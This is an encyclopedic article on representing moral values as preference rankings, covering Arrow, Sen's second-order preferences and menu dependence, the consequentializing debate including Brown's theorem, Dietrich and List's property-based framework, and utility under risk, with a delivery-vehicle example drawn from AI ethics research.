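# Representing moral values as preferences over options, and Sen's second-order preferences

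## Rankings, payoffs and constraints, and three places to put a moral judgement

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another. Enough of these comparisons form a ranking of everything the agent could choose. Economists have mostly used such rankings to describe what people want for themselves, but they can also express moral judgements. Someone who thinks it worse to lie than to disappoint a friend has ranked two options on moral grounds. Representing moral values as preferences means writing them as rankings, so that a human or artificial agent can consider them alongside its own interests and the limits on what it may do.

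The approach draws on social choice theory, the study of how the rankings of many people can combine into one. In 1974 Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who worked in that field, argued that morality requires judgement among preferences themselves, so that a moral code ranks rankings as well as the options in them. A preference about which preferences to have or to act on is a second-order preference. From about 2016, AI researchers looking for ways to build moral limits into decision-making software took up both preferences over options and second-order preferences.

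### Options and rankings

An option is one of the alternatives an agent can choose, described as an action, a resulting state, or both. For example, a delivery vehicle that can drive past a school or use the ring road, and can go fast or slow on either, has four options. Each has a payoff, a number for how well the option serves the delivery, leaving moral considerations aside. A separate moral ranking orders the same four options by moral value. In this ranking, driving slowly on the ring road ranks below driving fast there because a slow vehicle holds up ambulances.

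| Option | Payoff | Place by payoff | Place in the moral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast past the school | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow past the school | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Fast on the ring road | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow on the ring road | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The payoffs and the moral ranking give the same order for only one of the six pairs of options. Both put fast above slow on the ring road, but only the payoffs do so on the other road.

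The standard definitions come from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow wrote x R y for "x is at least as good as y" and required the relation R to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any x and y, x R y or y R x, or both. Transitivity means that if x R y and y R z, then x R z. The options tie when x R y and y R x both hold, and x is strictly better than y when y R x fails.

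Many moral rankings are partial, meaning they are transitive but leave some pairs uncompared. Arrow's definition of "strictly better" fails for these rankings, because if neither x R y nor y R x holds, it makes each option strictly better than the other. The usual fix is to call x strictly better than y only when x R y holds and y R x does not.

A gap of this kind is different from a tie. Suppose the vehicle's designers can compare the two speeds on each road but cannot weigh one road against the other. Now the school posts a crossing guard, which makes driving slowly past it a little better than before. If that option had tied with driving fast on the ring road, it would now be strictly better, since in Arrow's system anything strictly better than one of two tied options is strictly better than the other as well. With a gap, the designers may still be unable to rank the two.

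Gaps in a ranking also create a difference between best and maximal options. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is strictly better. Every best option is maximal, and in a complete ranking every maximal option is also best. In the designers' partial ranking, driving fast on the ring road and driving slowly past the school are both maximal, but neither is best. An agent instructed to choose the best option therefore has nothing to choose, while one instructed to choose a maximal option has two candidates and needs some other ground for deciding between them. If it uses payoffs to decide, it drives slowly past the school, 7 against 6, whereas the complete moral ranking in the table puts fast driving on the ring road first.

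Transitivity matters because without it there may be no maximal option. In Arrow's example, a community of three voters faces disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first voter ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war to hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament to cold war. Although each voter's ranking is consistent, a majority prefers disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so every alternative loses to another. Designers who polled three safety reviewers about the vehicle's routes could end up with the same kind of cycle.

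Arrow's chooser also ranks the options before learning which will be available, then takes the highest-ranked available option. A road closure removes an option without changing the order of the rest. This model excludes menu-dependent rankings, in which the order of two options depends on what else is available.

### Payoffs and constraints as rankings

Any set of payoffs induces a ranking in which x is at least as good as y when the payoff of x is at least as large. Numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive, so the induced ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking with gaps therefore cannot come from a single payoff per option. An induced ranking also contains less information than the payoffs. Payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would put the vehicle's options in the same order as 10, 7, 6 and 3, but they would not show that slowing down at the school lowers the payoff by three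 units while switching from there to the fast ring road lowers it by only one more.

A hard constraint divides options into allowed and forbidden, which amounts to a ranking with two levels. Under the rule "never drive fast past the school", the vehicle's three allowed options tie at the top and the one forbidden option ranks below them. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) start with soft constraints, which give options degrees of satisfaction, and observe that a hard constraint is the special case with only two degrees.

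Translating a constraint into a ranking loses something, because a ranking only compares options, while a constraint excludes some of them. Suppose the rule is "never drive past the school", the ring road is closed, and the two remaining routes both pass the school. A ranking leaves these routes tied, so a chooser who takes the highest-ranked available option will take either. If the rule is a constraint, neither route is allowed and the vehicle stays where it is. A hard constraint is therefore a two-level ranking together with an instruction never to choose from the lower level.

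*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) uses constraints to express the categories of duty-based ethics. It defines an action as impermissible if it breaks any constraint, permissible if it satisfies them all and other actions do too, and obligatory if it is the only action that satisfies them all. Whether an action is obligatory therefore depends on which other actions are available. With both roads open and fast driving past the school forbidden, the vehicle has three permissible options. If the ring road closes, driving slowly past the school becomes obligatory.

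### The claim that ethics and preferences share a structure

If payoffs and constraints both reduce to rankings, perhaps ethical principles do too. Rossi, in *Moral Preferences* (2016), pointed out that research on preferences and voting had many requirements for rationality but didn't mention morality. For example, a butler robot with consistent preferences might still cook the cat when the fridge is empty. She described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions, with some actions incomparable. Preferences usually define a partial order over options, so she judged ethical theories and preferences "not that different".

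A year later, Loreggia and colleagues stated more firmly that ethical principles "define the same kind of structures as preferences", namely priority orderings over possible decisions. They conjectured from this that a machine will need its ethical requirements in the compact forms that AI researchers had already developed for preferences. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, repeated the claim and gave the practical reason for wanting it to be true, which is that two sets of priorities are easier to compare and combine in one formalism. They left open how to combine them when the ethics comes as rules and the agent learns its goal from data, or the other way round.

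The claim is plausible for two of the three main traditions in moral philosophy. Duty-based theories sort actions into a few categories, which form the levels of a ranking. Consequentialist theories score actions by their results, and the scores give a ranking. Virtue ethics fits less well. Greene and colleagues describe ethical behaviour in that tradition as coming from acquired dispositions that neither a set of rules nor a commitment to good consequences can adequately summarise. One could still list what a virtuous agent would choose in each situation, but the list would leave out the dispositions behind those choices.

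Even in the easier cases, much of the work has to be done before there are any options to rank. Loreggia and colleagues concede that Kant's criteria for sorting actions look nothing like a table of forbidden combinations. Greene and colleagues note that a simple rule such as "Don't lie" is not stated in terms of machine movements, so a machine that follows it has to recognise which acts of communication would be lies. The vehicle's four options already reflect this kind of recognition, because somebody has decided that the school is the feature of that road worth mentioning.

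Rossi's definition of an ethical theory includes context, so strictly speaking a theory corresponds to a set of rankings, one for each context. The table's moral ranking applies during school hours. At three in the morning, driving fast past the school may no longer rank last, and in that case the vehicle would need a different ranking.

Moral values and preferences can both be represented as orderings of options, so the same mathematics and algorithms apply to both. Routes ordered by length or by fuel use have this structure too. The shared structure does not make moral judgement a kind of wanting, and it gives no reason to trade moral value against payoff at some rate. Greene and colleagues asked whether a group of people and machines could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent, or whether the principles need different treatment, but left the question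 open. One problem with a dummy agent is that, in a majority vote, two agents who prefer a faster but less ethical option would outvote it.

### Three places for a moral judgement

If a moral judgement can take the form of a ranking, it can go into the single ranking the agent uses to choose, a second ranking of the same options, or a ranking of rankings.

Arrow took the first course. He distinguished a person's tastes, which order social states by the person's own direct consumption, from the person's values, which order them by both that consumption and general standards of equity. Values in this sense include all the person's desires, and Arrow held that values, rather than tastes, matter primarily for the good of society. The category is wider than morality, since he allowed that the added standards might be those of "pecuniary emulation", the wish to keep up with or outdo the neighbours.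 One of his examples is a member of the leisure class who ranks whole societies by his own relative income in each. Arrow also did not think the line between tastes and values was sharp, since a person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as his own.

A single ranking for the vehicle might be, from best to worst: slow past the school, fast on the ring road, fast past the school, slow on the ring road. Choosing from it is simple, because the agent takes the highest option available. But the ranking leaves out the reasons for its order, so a reader can't tell whether slow driving past the school comes first for the children's sake or because speeding fines are expensive. Sen objected to this kind of merging in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. Economists, he wrote, used one ordering to reflect a person's interests,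 represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do and describe what he actually does. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thought a person with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished two preference orderings, which he called ethical and subjective preferences in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi 1955). He explained the division more fully, using the terms moral and personal preferences, in a chapter reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982). Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but they give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and guide a person's thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments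 when he forces himself to be impartial. To find them, a person asks which of two societies he would rather live in if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in it. For a society of n people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, this leads Harsanyi to rank social arrangements by average utility, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n. In theory, then, people with very different personal preferences should share a moral ranking, provided they agree about what each person's utilities are and how to compare them between people.

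Harsanyi's moral preferences differ from Arrow's values. Arrow's ordering includes the person's own consumption at whatever weight the person gives it, whereas Harsanyi's excludes that weighting by definition, because a judgement unduly influenced by personal interest does not count as moral. Harsanyi also separated the moral ranking from its effect on what a person does, which may or may not be large. The vehicle's table follows his pattern, with payoffs in one column and moral places in another, and like his account it does not determine which takes priority when they conflict.

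Arrow had remarked that a truly general theory of social welfare must look at the entire system of values, "including values about values", but all the orderings in his notation are of social states. Sen supplied a higher-level ordering, the meta-ranking, which ranks rankings of options. The moral judgement lies in placing one ranking above another. For the vehicle, there are 24 possible rankings of the options without ties, 75 if ties are allowed, and 355 if some pairs of options can also be left unranked.

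A meta-ranking contains more information than a moral ranking of options. If a meta-ranking has a single ranking at the top, that ranking is the moral ranking of the options, but the moral ranking doesn't determine the rest of the meta-ranking. Suppose two vehicles have rankings that each differ from the moral one on a single pair. One vehicle prefers slow to fast on the ring road, and the other prefers fast to slow past the school. Most people would say that the second has the worse ranking, but we can't infer this from the moral ranking, because it orders only the four combinations of route and speed, not errors about them. Comparing the errors requires either a further judgement or a rule for measuring the distance between rankings. Loreggia and colleagues proposed adding such a rule.

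The AI literature cites Sen's 1974 work for moral judgements about options and for moral judgements about rankings of options. *Moral Preferences* and *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* cite it for the ranking of rankings. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), which models how people judge breaches of established rules, cites it alongside Harsanyi for the claim about options that one decision is more morally acceptable than another if our moral values favour its impact on others. Rossi and Mattei cite it for the observation that people often limit their decisions by moral, religious or business priorities, which also concerns options. The claims about options don't imply the claim about rankings, or the reverse. Harsanyi's two sets of preferences are enough for the claim about options, and neither set ranks rankings. Someone could also hold that some preference rankings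 are morally better than others while denying that moral judgements are preferences.

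## Deciding what the moral ranking ranks: actions, states or whole histories

The delivery vehicle's moral ranking orders four actions, each a choice of road and speed. Its designers could have ranked the resulting states instead, comparing how many children end up at risk and how many minutes an ambulance loses. The two methods often give the same order, but they give different orders when an agent can break a moral rule to stop other people from breaking it.

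### Killing one person to prevent five killings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless one person, call her Anna, kills a sixth. Anna can take two actions, killing or refusing. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong ranks refusing first, no matter how many people the mafia will kill.

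Suppose we rank states by how many killings they contain, with fewer ranked higher and all killings treated alike. If Anna kills the sixth stranger, there is one killing, and if she refuses, the mafia kills five people. The state in which she kills therefore ranks first, and an agent that aims for the highest-ranked state kills the stranger. Treating a killing as far worse than an accidental death doesn't change this, because five killings by the mafia are still worse than one by Anna.

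The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights", since it minimises violations of rights as utilitarianism maximises happiness. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) recounts his objection that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations overall.

Utilitarians think that Anna should kill. Many people think she should not, and a method for representing moral values should be able to express their view whether or not it is correct. A ranking of kinds of action can do this easily. But it uses the same two labels, "killing" and "refusing", whether the mafia threatens five people or five million, so it cannot express the view that killing becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake. Nor can it guide the choice between sending a lifeboat to two swimmers and sending it to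 twenty, because both options are rescues and differ only in their results.

### Rankings indexed to an agent and a time

A ranking of outcomes can keep the prohibition if it takes account of who does the killing.

| | Anna kills one | Anna refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Killings by anyone | 1 | 5 |
| Killings by Anna | 1 | 0 |
| Killings by the mafia | 0 | 5 |

The state ranking used the first row. If Anna uses the second row, refusing comes first. A bystander who kills nobody in either case can still use the first row and hope that Anna kills. They then rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, and neither is mistaken. Sen defended rankings of this sort in 1983 under the name of evaluator relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual argument for them is that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct. The argument applies to smaller wrongs too.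 If Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, he has a reason to prefer the outcome with two broken promises, because neither is his.

Indexing the ranking to the agent is not always enough to preserve a prohibition on killing. Suppose Anna gave five people a slow poison yesterday and can save them only by killing a sixth person today. If she refuses, she will have killed five people, and if she kills today, she will have killed one. A ranking that counts all her killings therefore favours killing the sixth person. To preserve the prohibition, the ranking must count only the killings she would commit through what she does at the time of choosing, which are one if she kills and none if she refuses.

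S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, therefore describes the value in such rankings as relative to both an agent and a time. For example, he treats an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Whose lies count is a separate question from whether any number can represent such an absolute priority.

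Some philosophers find the agent index morally unattractive. Christopher Howard argued in 2021 that it explains Anna's refusal by a self-indulgent wish to keep her own hands clean, when the real reason is that the stranger is not hers to use. Douglas Portmore replies that a duty to respect the stranger can itself be the reason Anna ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill him. That seems a fair answer to the charge of self-indulgence, though it leaves open whether the preference explains anything further. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to represent the prohibition, because the index identifies whose act it is, and the reasons for caring about that can be given separately.

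### Outcomes that include the choice

Sen drew a more general distinction in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is the end result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also covers the process that led to it, including the act of choosing. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair but will not rush to take it herself. The culmination outcome is the same whether the host seats her there or she takes the chair herself, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because she got the chair in different ways.

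In Anna's case, the culmination outcomes are one person dead and five people dead. The comprehensive outcomes add who killed them and by what choice. Brown extends the idea by treating the outcome of an action as an entire possible world, with its complete history. A ranking of whole histories is a ranking of states if it depends only on how the histories end, and it amounts to a ranking of actions if it depends only on what the agent does at the moment of choice. It can also combine the two, as it must to represent the view that the prohibition no longer holds once enough lives are at stake.

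More detail does not remove the need for an index, however. In an example adapted from Brown, there are two possible histories. Of two agents, Anna and Ben, only Anna violates a right in the first history and only Ben does in the second. Someone who regards rights as side constraints thinks that Anna should choose the second history and Ben the first. A single ranking cannot place each history above the other, even though both already include who violated what.

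### Menu dependence and the last apple

Whether a choice is rude or decent depends partly on what else the chooser could have taken. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used this to argue that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

One of his examples concerns a guest at a dinner table. The fruit basket holds a single apple, and she can have the apple (y) or nothing (x). She decides to behave decently and has nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Writing C(S) for what she chooses from a menu S, her two choices are

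C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These choices violate what Sen called condition α, which requires that anyone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. The guest chooses y from three options but rejects it when one of the others is removed. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) point out in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that the two choices together also violate most of the other standard consistency conditions in economics.

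No ranking of x, y and z can produce these choices. She chooses only x from the smaller menu, so x must be strictly better than y, and y cannot be the best option on any menu that contains x. Allowing the ranking to be incomplete doesn't help, because an option isn't even maximal when a strictly better one is on the menu.

The obvious repair is to describe the options more fully, so that taking y and leaving z is a different option from taking y and leaving nothing. She could then rank the options in this order, from best to worst: take y and leave z, take z and leave y, take nothing, take the last apple. With one apple in the basket, the menu has only the last two options, and she takes nothing. With two apples, it has the first three, and she takes y. Condition α holds, since the option she chooses from the larger menu isn't on the smaller one. She can also settle her ranking before she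 sees the basket, as Arrow required of a chooser.

Sen doubted this repair. He thought it hopeless to look for consistency between menus if an option's description changes exactly when the menu does.

Bossert and Suzumura propose a solution that keeps the descriptions of the options unchanged and adds a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that a norm forbids the agent to choose from it. For the guest, the list has one entry, taking y from {x, y}. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the other options the norm permits. Her ranking can place each apple above taking nothing, which is presumably what she prefers. When one apple is left, the norm permits her only to take nothing, and when there are two, she takes y. The norm is a hard constraint, except that it forbids an option on one menu and allows the same option on another.

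The list of forbidden options has to come from somewhere other than the choices it explains. Otherwise one could explain any series of choices by declaring every rejected option forbidden and ranking all the options equal. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu, but say they don't recommend every norm that can be written this way. Their method therefore shows how to combine a norm with a ranking, but it supports Sen's point that something outside the choices has to supply the norm.

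Menus can also affect choice by providing information. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he accepts rather than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. These choices also violate condition α, but they do so because he has learned from the offer what kind of house it is, not because he follows a norm about menus. Bossert and Suzumura explain them with an ordinary ranking in which tea in a house without cocaine beats staying at home, and staying at home beats tea in a house with it. When only tea is offered, he thinks it likely enough that the house has no cocaine to take the chance. When cocaine is offered too, he knows that it does. Anyone building a moral ranking from observed choices would want to tell this case from that of the guest with the apple, because explaining the guest's choice requires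 a rule of conduct, while explaining this man's requires only a change in his beliefs.

### The consequentializing programme

A ranking can represent both Anna's refusal and the guest's good manners once it covers richer outcomes, though at first neither seems to fit a ranking. Some philosophers have proposed that this approach always works. To consequentialize a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes for which the rule "choose an outcome that no available outcome outranks" makes the same acts right and wrong as the theory does. The name comes from consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome ranks.

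James Dreier set out the method in 1993, in a passage that Brown quotes. One takes the features of an action that are relevant under the theory and builds them "into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Dreier and Portmore later argued that every plausible moral theory has a counterpart built this way.

The most direct way to find such a ranking is to work backwards from the theory's verdicts. For each choice, this method ranks the outcomes of all the permissible acts above the outcomes of all the impermissible ones. If the theory also treats some permissible acts as morally better than others, the method ranks their outcomes higher still. Whenever the method can be applied, the ranking matches the theory perfectly, but it contains nothing that wasn't already in the verdicts.

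Dreier was content with that. He compared a theory and its counterpart to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, two notations for one view, and concluded that the division between consequentialists and their opponents doesn't matter much. Portmore also wants the ranking to fit our independent judgements about what people ought to prefer, because he thinks an outcome ranks higher when the agent ought to prefer it. Suppose a theory requires a parent to turn a guilty daughter in to the police, but most of us think the parent ought to prefer that she goes free. If we derived the ranking from the theory alone, we would have to rank her being turned in above her going free. Portmore would use the theory's verdict and our judgement about preference to correct each other, even if the final ranking no longer matches the theory exactly.

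A third motive is practical. Seth Lazar, who defends a duty-based theory, recasts it as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use the tools of decision theory when the agent is uncertain what its acts will cause. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why anything is wrong. Anyone who wants to build moral values into a decision-making agent is in much the same position. A ranking is attractive because existing methods can process it, and it mainly needs to give the right verdicts.

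Some verdicts need more than one ranking. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger beside you has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve more pain, but most people would say you may also give it away. Self-other utilitarianism, which Theodore Sider proposed in 1993, handles this with two rankings, one by everyone's well-being and one by the well-being of everyone except the agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin ranks higher on the first and giving it away ranks higher on the second, so you may do either.

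### Brown's limits

To test the claim that every moral theory can be recast as consequentialist, Brown proved exactly what a single ranking of outcomes requires. He represents a theory by a rightness function R. For an agent i facing a finite set A of possible worlds, Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds in A that the agent is permitted to bring about. The theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every agent and every A, Rᵢ(A) is the set of highest-ranked worlds in A. Brown shows that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions.

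- *Agent neutrality*: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Two agents with the same alternatives have the same permissible choices.
- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty. Something is always permissible.
- *Dominance*: if x and y both belong to A and to B, and x is right in A while y is wrong in A, then y is wrong in B. Once x has made y wrong, y stays wrong wherever x is available.

Any theory with such a ranking meets the conditions. To prove the converse, Brown constructs a ranking from choices between two worlds, counting y as at least as good as x when y is permissible out of {x, y}. The ranking is complete because at least one of the two is always permissible.

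To see that it is transitive, suppose that y is at least as good as x and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then in a choice between x and z, z is wrong and x is right. By dominance, z is also wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, contrary to our assumption. So y is wrong among the three. By the same reasoning applied to x and y, x is wrong too. All three are therefore wrong, which the second condition rules out.

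This ranking also gives the correct results for larger menus. If x is right in A, it must be permissible when compared with each other member of A separately, because otherwise dominance would make it wrong in A. So x is among the highest-ranked members of A. If x is wrong in A, some other member y is right in A. Dominance then makes x wrong when y is the only alternative, so x ranks below y. Given agent neutrality, the same ranking applies to everyone.

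The theorem gives a precise test, and several familiar theories fail it. One is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much total well-being as every alternative. Brown shows this by comparing two situations.

| World | Total well-being | Right in situation 1? | Right in situation 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| w₂ | 80 | No | Yes |
| w₃ | 120 | Yes | Not available |
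| w₄ | 60 | Not available | No |

In situation 1 the threshold is 96, and w₂ falls short. In situation 2 it is 80, and w₂ just reaches it. But w₁ is right in both situations, so by dominance w₂ should be wrong in situation 2 as well. Self-other utilitarianism fails in a similar way. So does the rule about the last apple, since taking nothing rules out y in the smaller menu but not in the larger one.

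Theories with absolute prohibitions can fail the second condition. If every available act violates someone's rights and no violation is ever permissible, the agent faces a moral dilemma and can only act wrongly. But a complete, transitive ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson would allow a cyclic ranking, like the one Arrow's three voters produced, in which every option is ranked below another. This reproduces the dilemma but gives up transitivity. Brown also considers rankings with gaps, but argues that a consequentialist would have to permit any option that no other option outranks, and a finite set of options always contains one.

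The prohibition on killing fails agent neutrality, as Anna and Ben's two histories showed. The natural reply is to rank pairs of a world and an agent, so that the same history can rank differently for Anna and for Ben. Brown objects that too many such rankings will fit. Anna's clean record could rank above or below Ben's without changing what either person should do, since neither ever chooses between the two. If many rankings fit equally well, he argues, there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. He objects similarly to ranking pairs of a world and a menu.

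This is a serious objection for Brown's purpose, because he is asking whether everyone who accepts a theory pursues one common good. It is less of a problem for representing one agent's values. Brown compares different agents only in the last step of his proof, so a theory that meets the other two conditions has one complete ranking for each agent, and Anna can act on hers without knowing how it compares with Ben's. Indexing to menus is different, because a ranking for a single menu has to reproduce only the verdict on that menu, whereas Anna's ranking has to give the right answer on every menu she might face, and it can fail to.

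Brown also concedes that agent neutrality restricts a theory only if different agents could face the same alternatives. If Ben could not bring about any of the worlds that Anna could, the condition never applies. A single ranking could then place the worlds in which an agent commits a violation low among the worlds that agent can choose. The limits of the programme therefore depend partly on which choices we regard as possible and how finely we distinguish their outcomes.

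### How finely to describe an option

The philosopher John Broome took up the second of these issues in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice has preferences that run in a circle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But offered a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn it down.

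Maurice can defend himself in the same way as the guest with the apple. He may say that staying at home after refusing a trip to the mountains is a different option from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, which is not circular. Broome worries that everybody can use this defence. If any difference between two situations makes their options different, then nobody's preferences are ever intransitive, and the requirement of consistency rules nothing out.

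Dietrich and List (2017) argue in *What Matters and How it Matters* that if the description of an option includes the whole context in which someone chooses it, every moral theory has a binary relation that fits it, because each option then occurs in only one context. When there are no dilemmas, the relation needs only two levels, with every option that is permissible in its context on the upper level and all the others on the lower. The same method would work for an arbitrary rule, such as one that allowed guests to take the last apple only from a blue bowl. Dietrich and List call the resulting relation completely uninformative because it only restates the theory's verdicts.

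Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice or taking the last of something might be such a difference, but the colour of the bowl is not. Requiring consistency then rules out some choices again, since someone who treats the blue bowl and the red one differently can no longer claim to be choosing between different options. But somebody has to judge which differences justify a preference before anyone can test the ranking. That is a judgement about value, so Broome's solution fits well with Sen's claim that consistency depends on something external to choice.

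### Ranking properties instead of options

Dietrich and List propose describing a choice by a simple option x and a context K, which can include the agent, the menu and the surrounding circumstances. Wolfgang Schwarz (2023) explains that this approach splits finely described alternatives into coarse options and a context that all the options on a menu share. Some properties depend only on the option, such as whether a meal is vegetarian. Others depend only on the context, such as whether the menu offers at least two dishes. Relational properties, such as whether a dish has the most calories on the menu, depend on both.

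Their representation of a moral theory then has two parts. A relevance function N picks out the properties that matter in each context, and N(x, K) is the set of those that x has in K. A weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties, so that S ⊵ T means that S at least weakly outweighs T. An option is permissible when its relevant properties at least weakly outweigh those of every available option. In symbols, with [K] for the options available in K,

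R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for all y in [K]}.

Dietrich and List illustrate the need for this with a variant of Sen's apple, in which politeness forbids taking the biggest piece of cake. A guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, only the small one is permissible. No ranking of the three pieces fits both verdicts, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to tie and the second requires the small one to be strictly better. In their framework, the only relevant property needed is being the biggest piece on offer. A set of properties that lacks this one outweighs a set that includes it, and two sets that lack it tie. This yields the verdicts on both menus and on those for any other cake. Satisficing utilitarianism needs only the property of having at least 0.8 times the total welfare of every alternative.

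Dietrich and List treat killing in the same way, using Bernard Williams's case of Jim. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people, and offers to let nine of them go if Jim kills the tenth. Dietrich and List describe each option by the number of deaths and the person who does the killing, so Jim's options are (1, Jim) and (10, Captain). If a theory only minimises deaths, the number of deaths is the only relevant property, and Jim should accept. A theory that prohibits killing adds a relational property, that the person choosing does the killing. Any set of properties that includes this one ranks below any set that doesn't, so Jim has to decline. When the captain chooses, (10, Captain) has this property and is impermissible, although the option is described the same way in both contexts.

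In this second theory, a set that includes killing by the agent doesn't outweigh anything, not even itself. An agent whose every option involves killing therefore has no permissible choice, so the framework can represent the moral dilemmas that Brown's single ranking excludes.

It also offers two ways to write an agent-relative theory. Ethical egoism, for example, holds that everyone should pursue their own welfare. It can be written with a different relevant property for each agent (Anna's welfare for Anna, Ben's for Ben) or with one relevant property for everybody, "the agent's own welfare". Both versions give the same verdicts, but Dietrich and List classify the first as consequentialist and the second as non-consequentialist.

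This is a good reply to Brown, because it represents theories that his conditions exclude. It only partly answers Broome. If "being option x in context K" may count as a relevant property, the framework fits every possible rightness function and is as empty as a ranking of fully described options. Dietrich and List recognise this and suggest excluding such properties, but someone still has to decide which properties are admissible, much as Broome has to decide which differences justify a preference. Dietrich and List's framework does make the decision easier to inspect, because a rule that depended on the colour of the bowl would have to list colour as a relevant property, and a critic could then ask why colour is relevant.

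An agent that works this way has a list of relevant properties and a rule for weighing them, and it ranks its options when it learns its context. For the vehicle, the time of day and the closure of a road would belong to the context, while route and speed would remain the options. In a fixed context, comparing the options' relevant properties gives an ordinary moral ranking, provided the weighing relation is transitive and reflexive (every set of properties is at least as good as itself).

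## Turning a moral ranking into numbers

Most decision-making software maximises a number. To use a moral ranking in such software, designers must convert it into a utility function, which gives each option x a number u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can always be represented by numbers. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so u(x) can't be lower than u(y). If x is strictly better than y, u(x) is higher, because x is counted in u(x) but not in u(y). In the delivery vehicle's moral ranking, driving fast on the ring road gets 4, driving slowly there gets 3, driving slowly past the school gets 2 and driving fast past it gets 1.

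These numbers show only the order of the options, so the 4 and the 2 don't mean that one option is twice as good as the other. This doesn't matter as long as the outcome of each action is known, because the vehicle only has to pick the option with the highest number.

### Choice under risk

When the results of an action are uncertain, choosing well depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates risky choice with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. Suppose a cure has utility 100, relief 90 and death −100. The expected utility of a drug is the sum of the utilities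 of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Drug A scores 90, while B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe A. If relief had utility −10, the three outcomes would still be in the same order, but A would score −10 and B would still score 0, so expected utility would favor B over A despite its 50% chance of killing the patient.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which a ranking determines numbers that can be used to evaluate risky choices. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states these conditions for a ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

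- *Completeness* and *transitivity*: these are Arrow's two conditions, applied to lotteries.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then for some probability α, a lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise is exactly as good as q.

A ranking meets all four conditions if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some function u of outcomes. The only other functions that give the same ranking in this way have the form au + b, with a greater than zero. The numbers therefore show the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their order.

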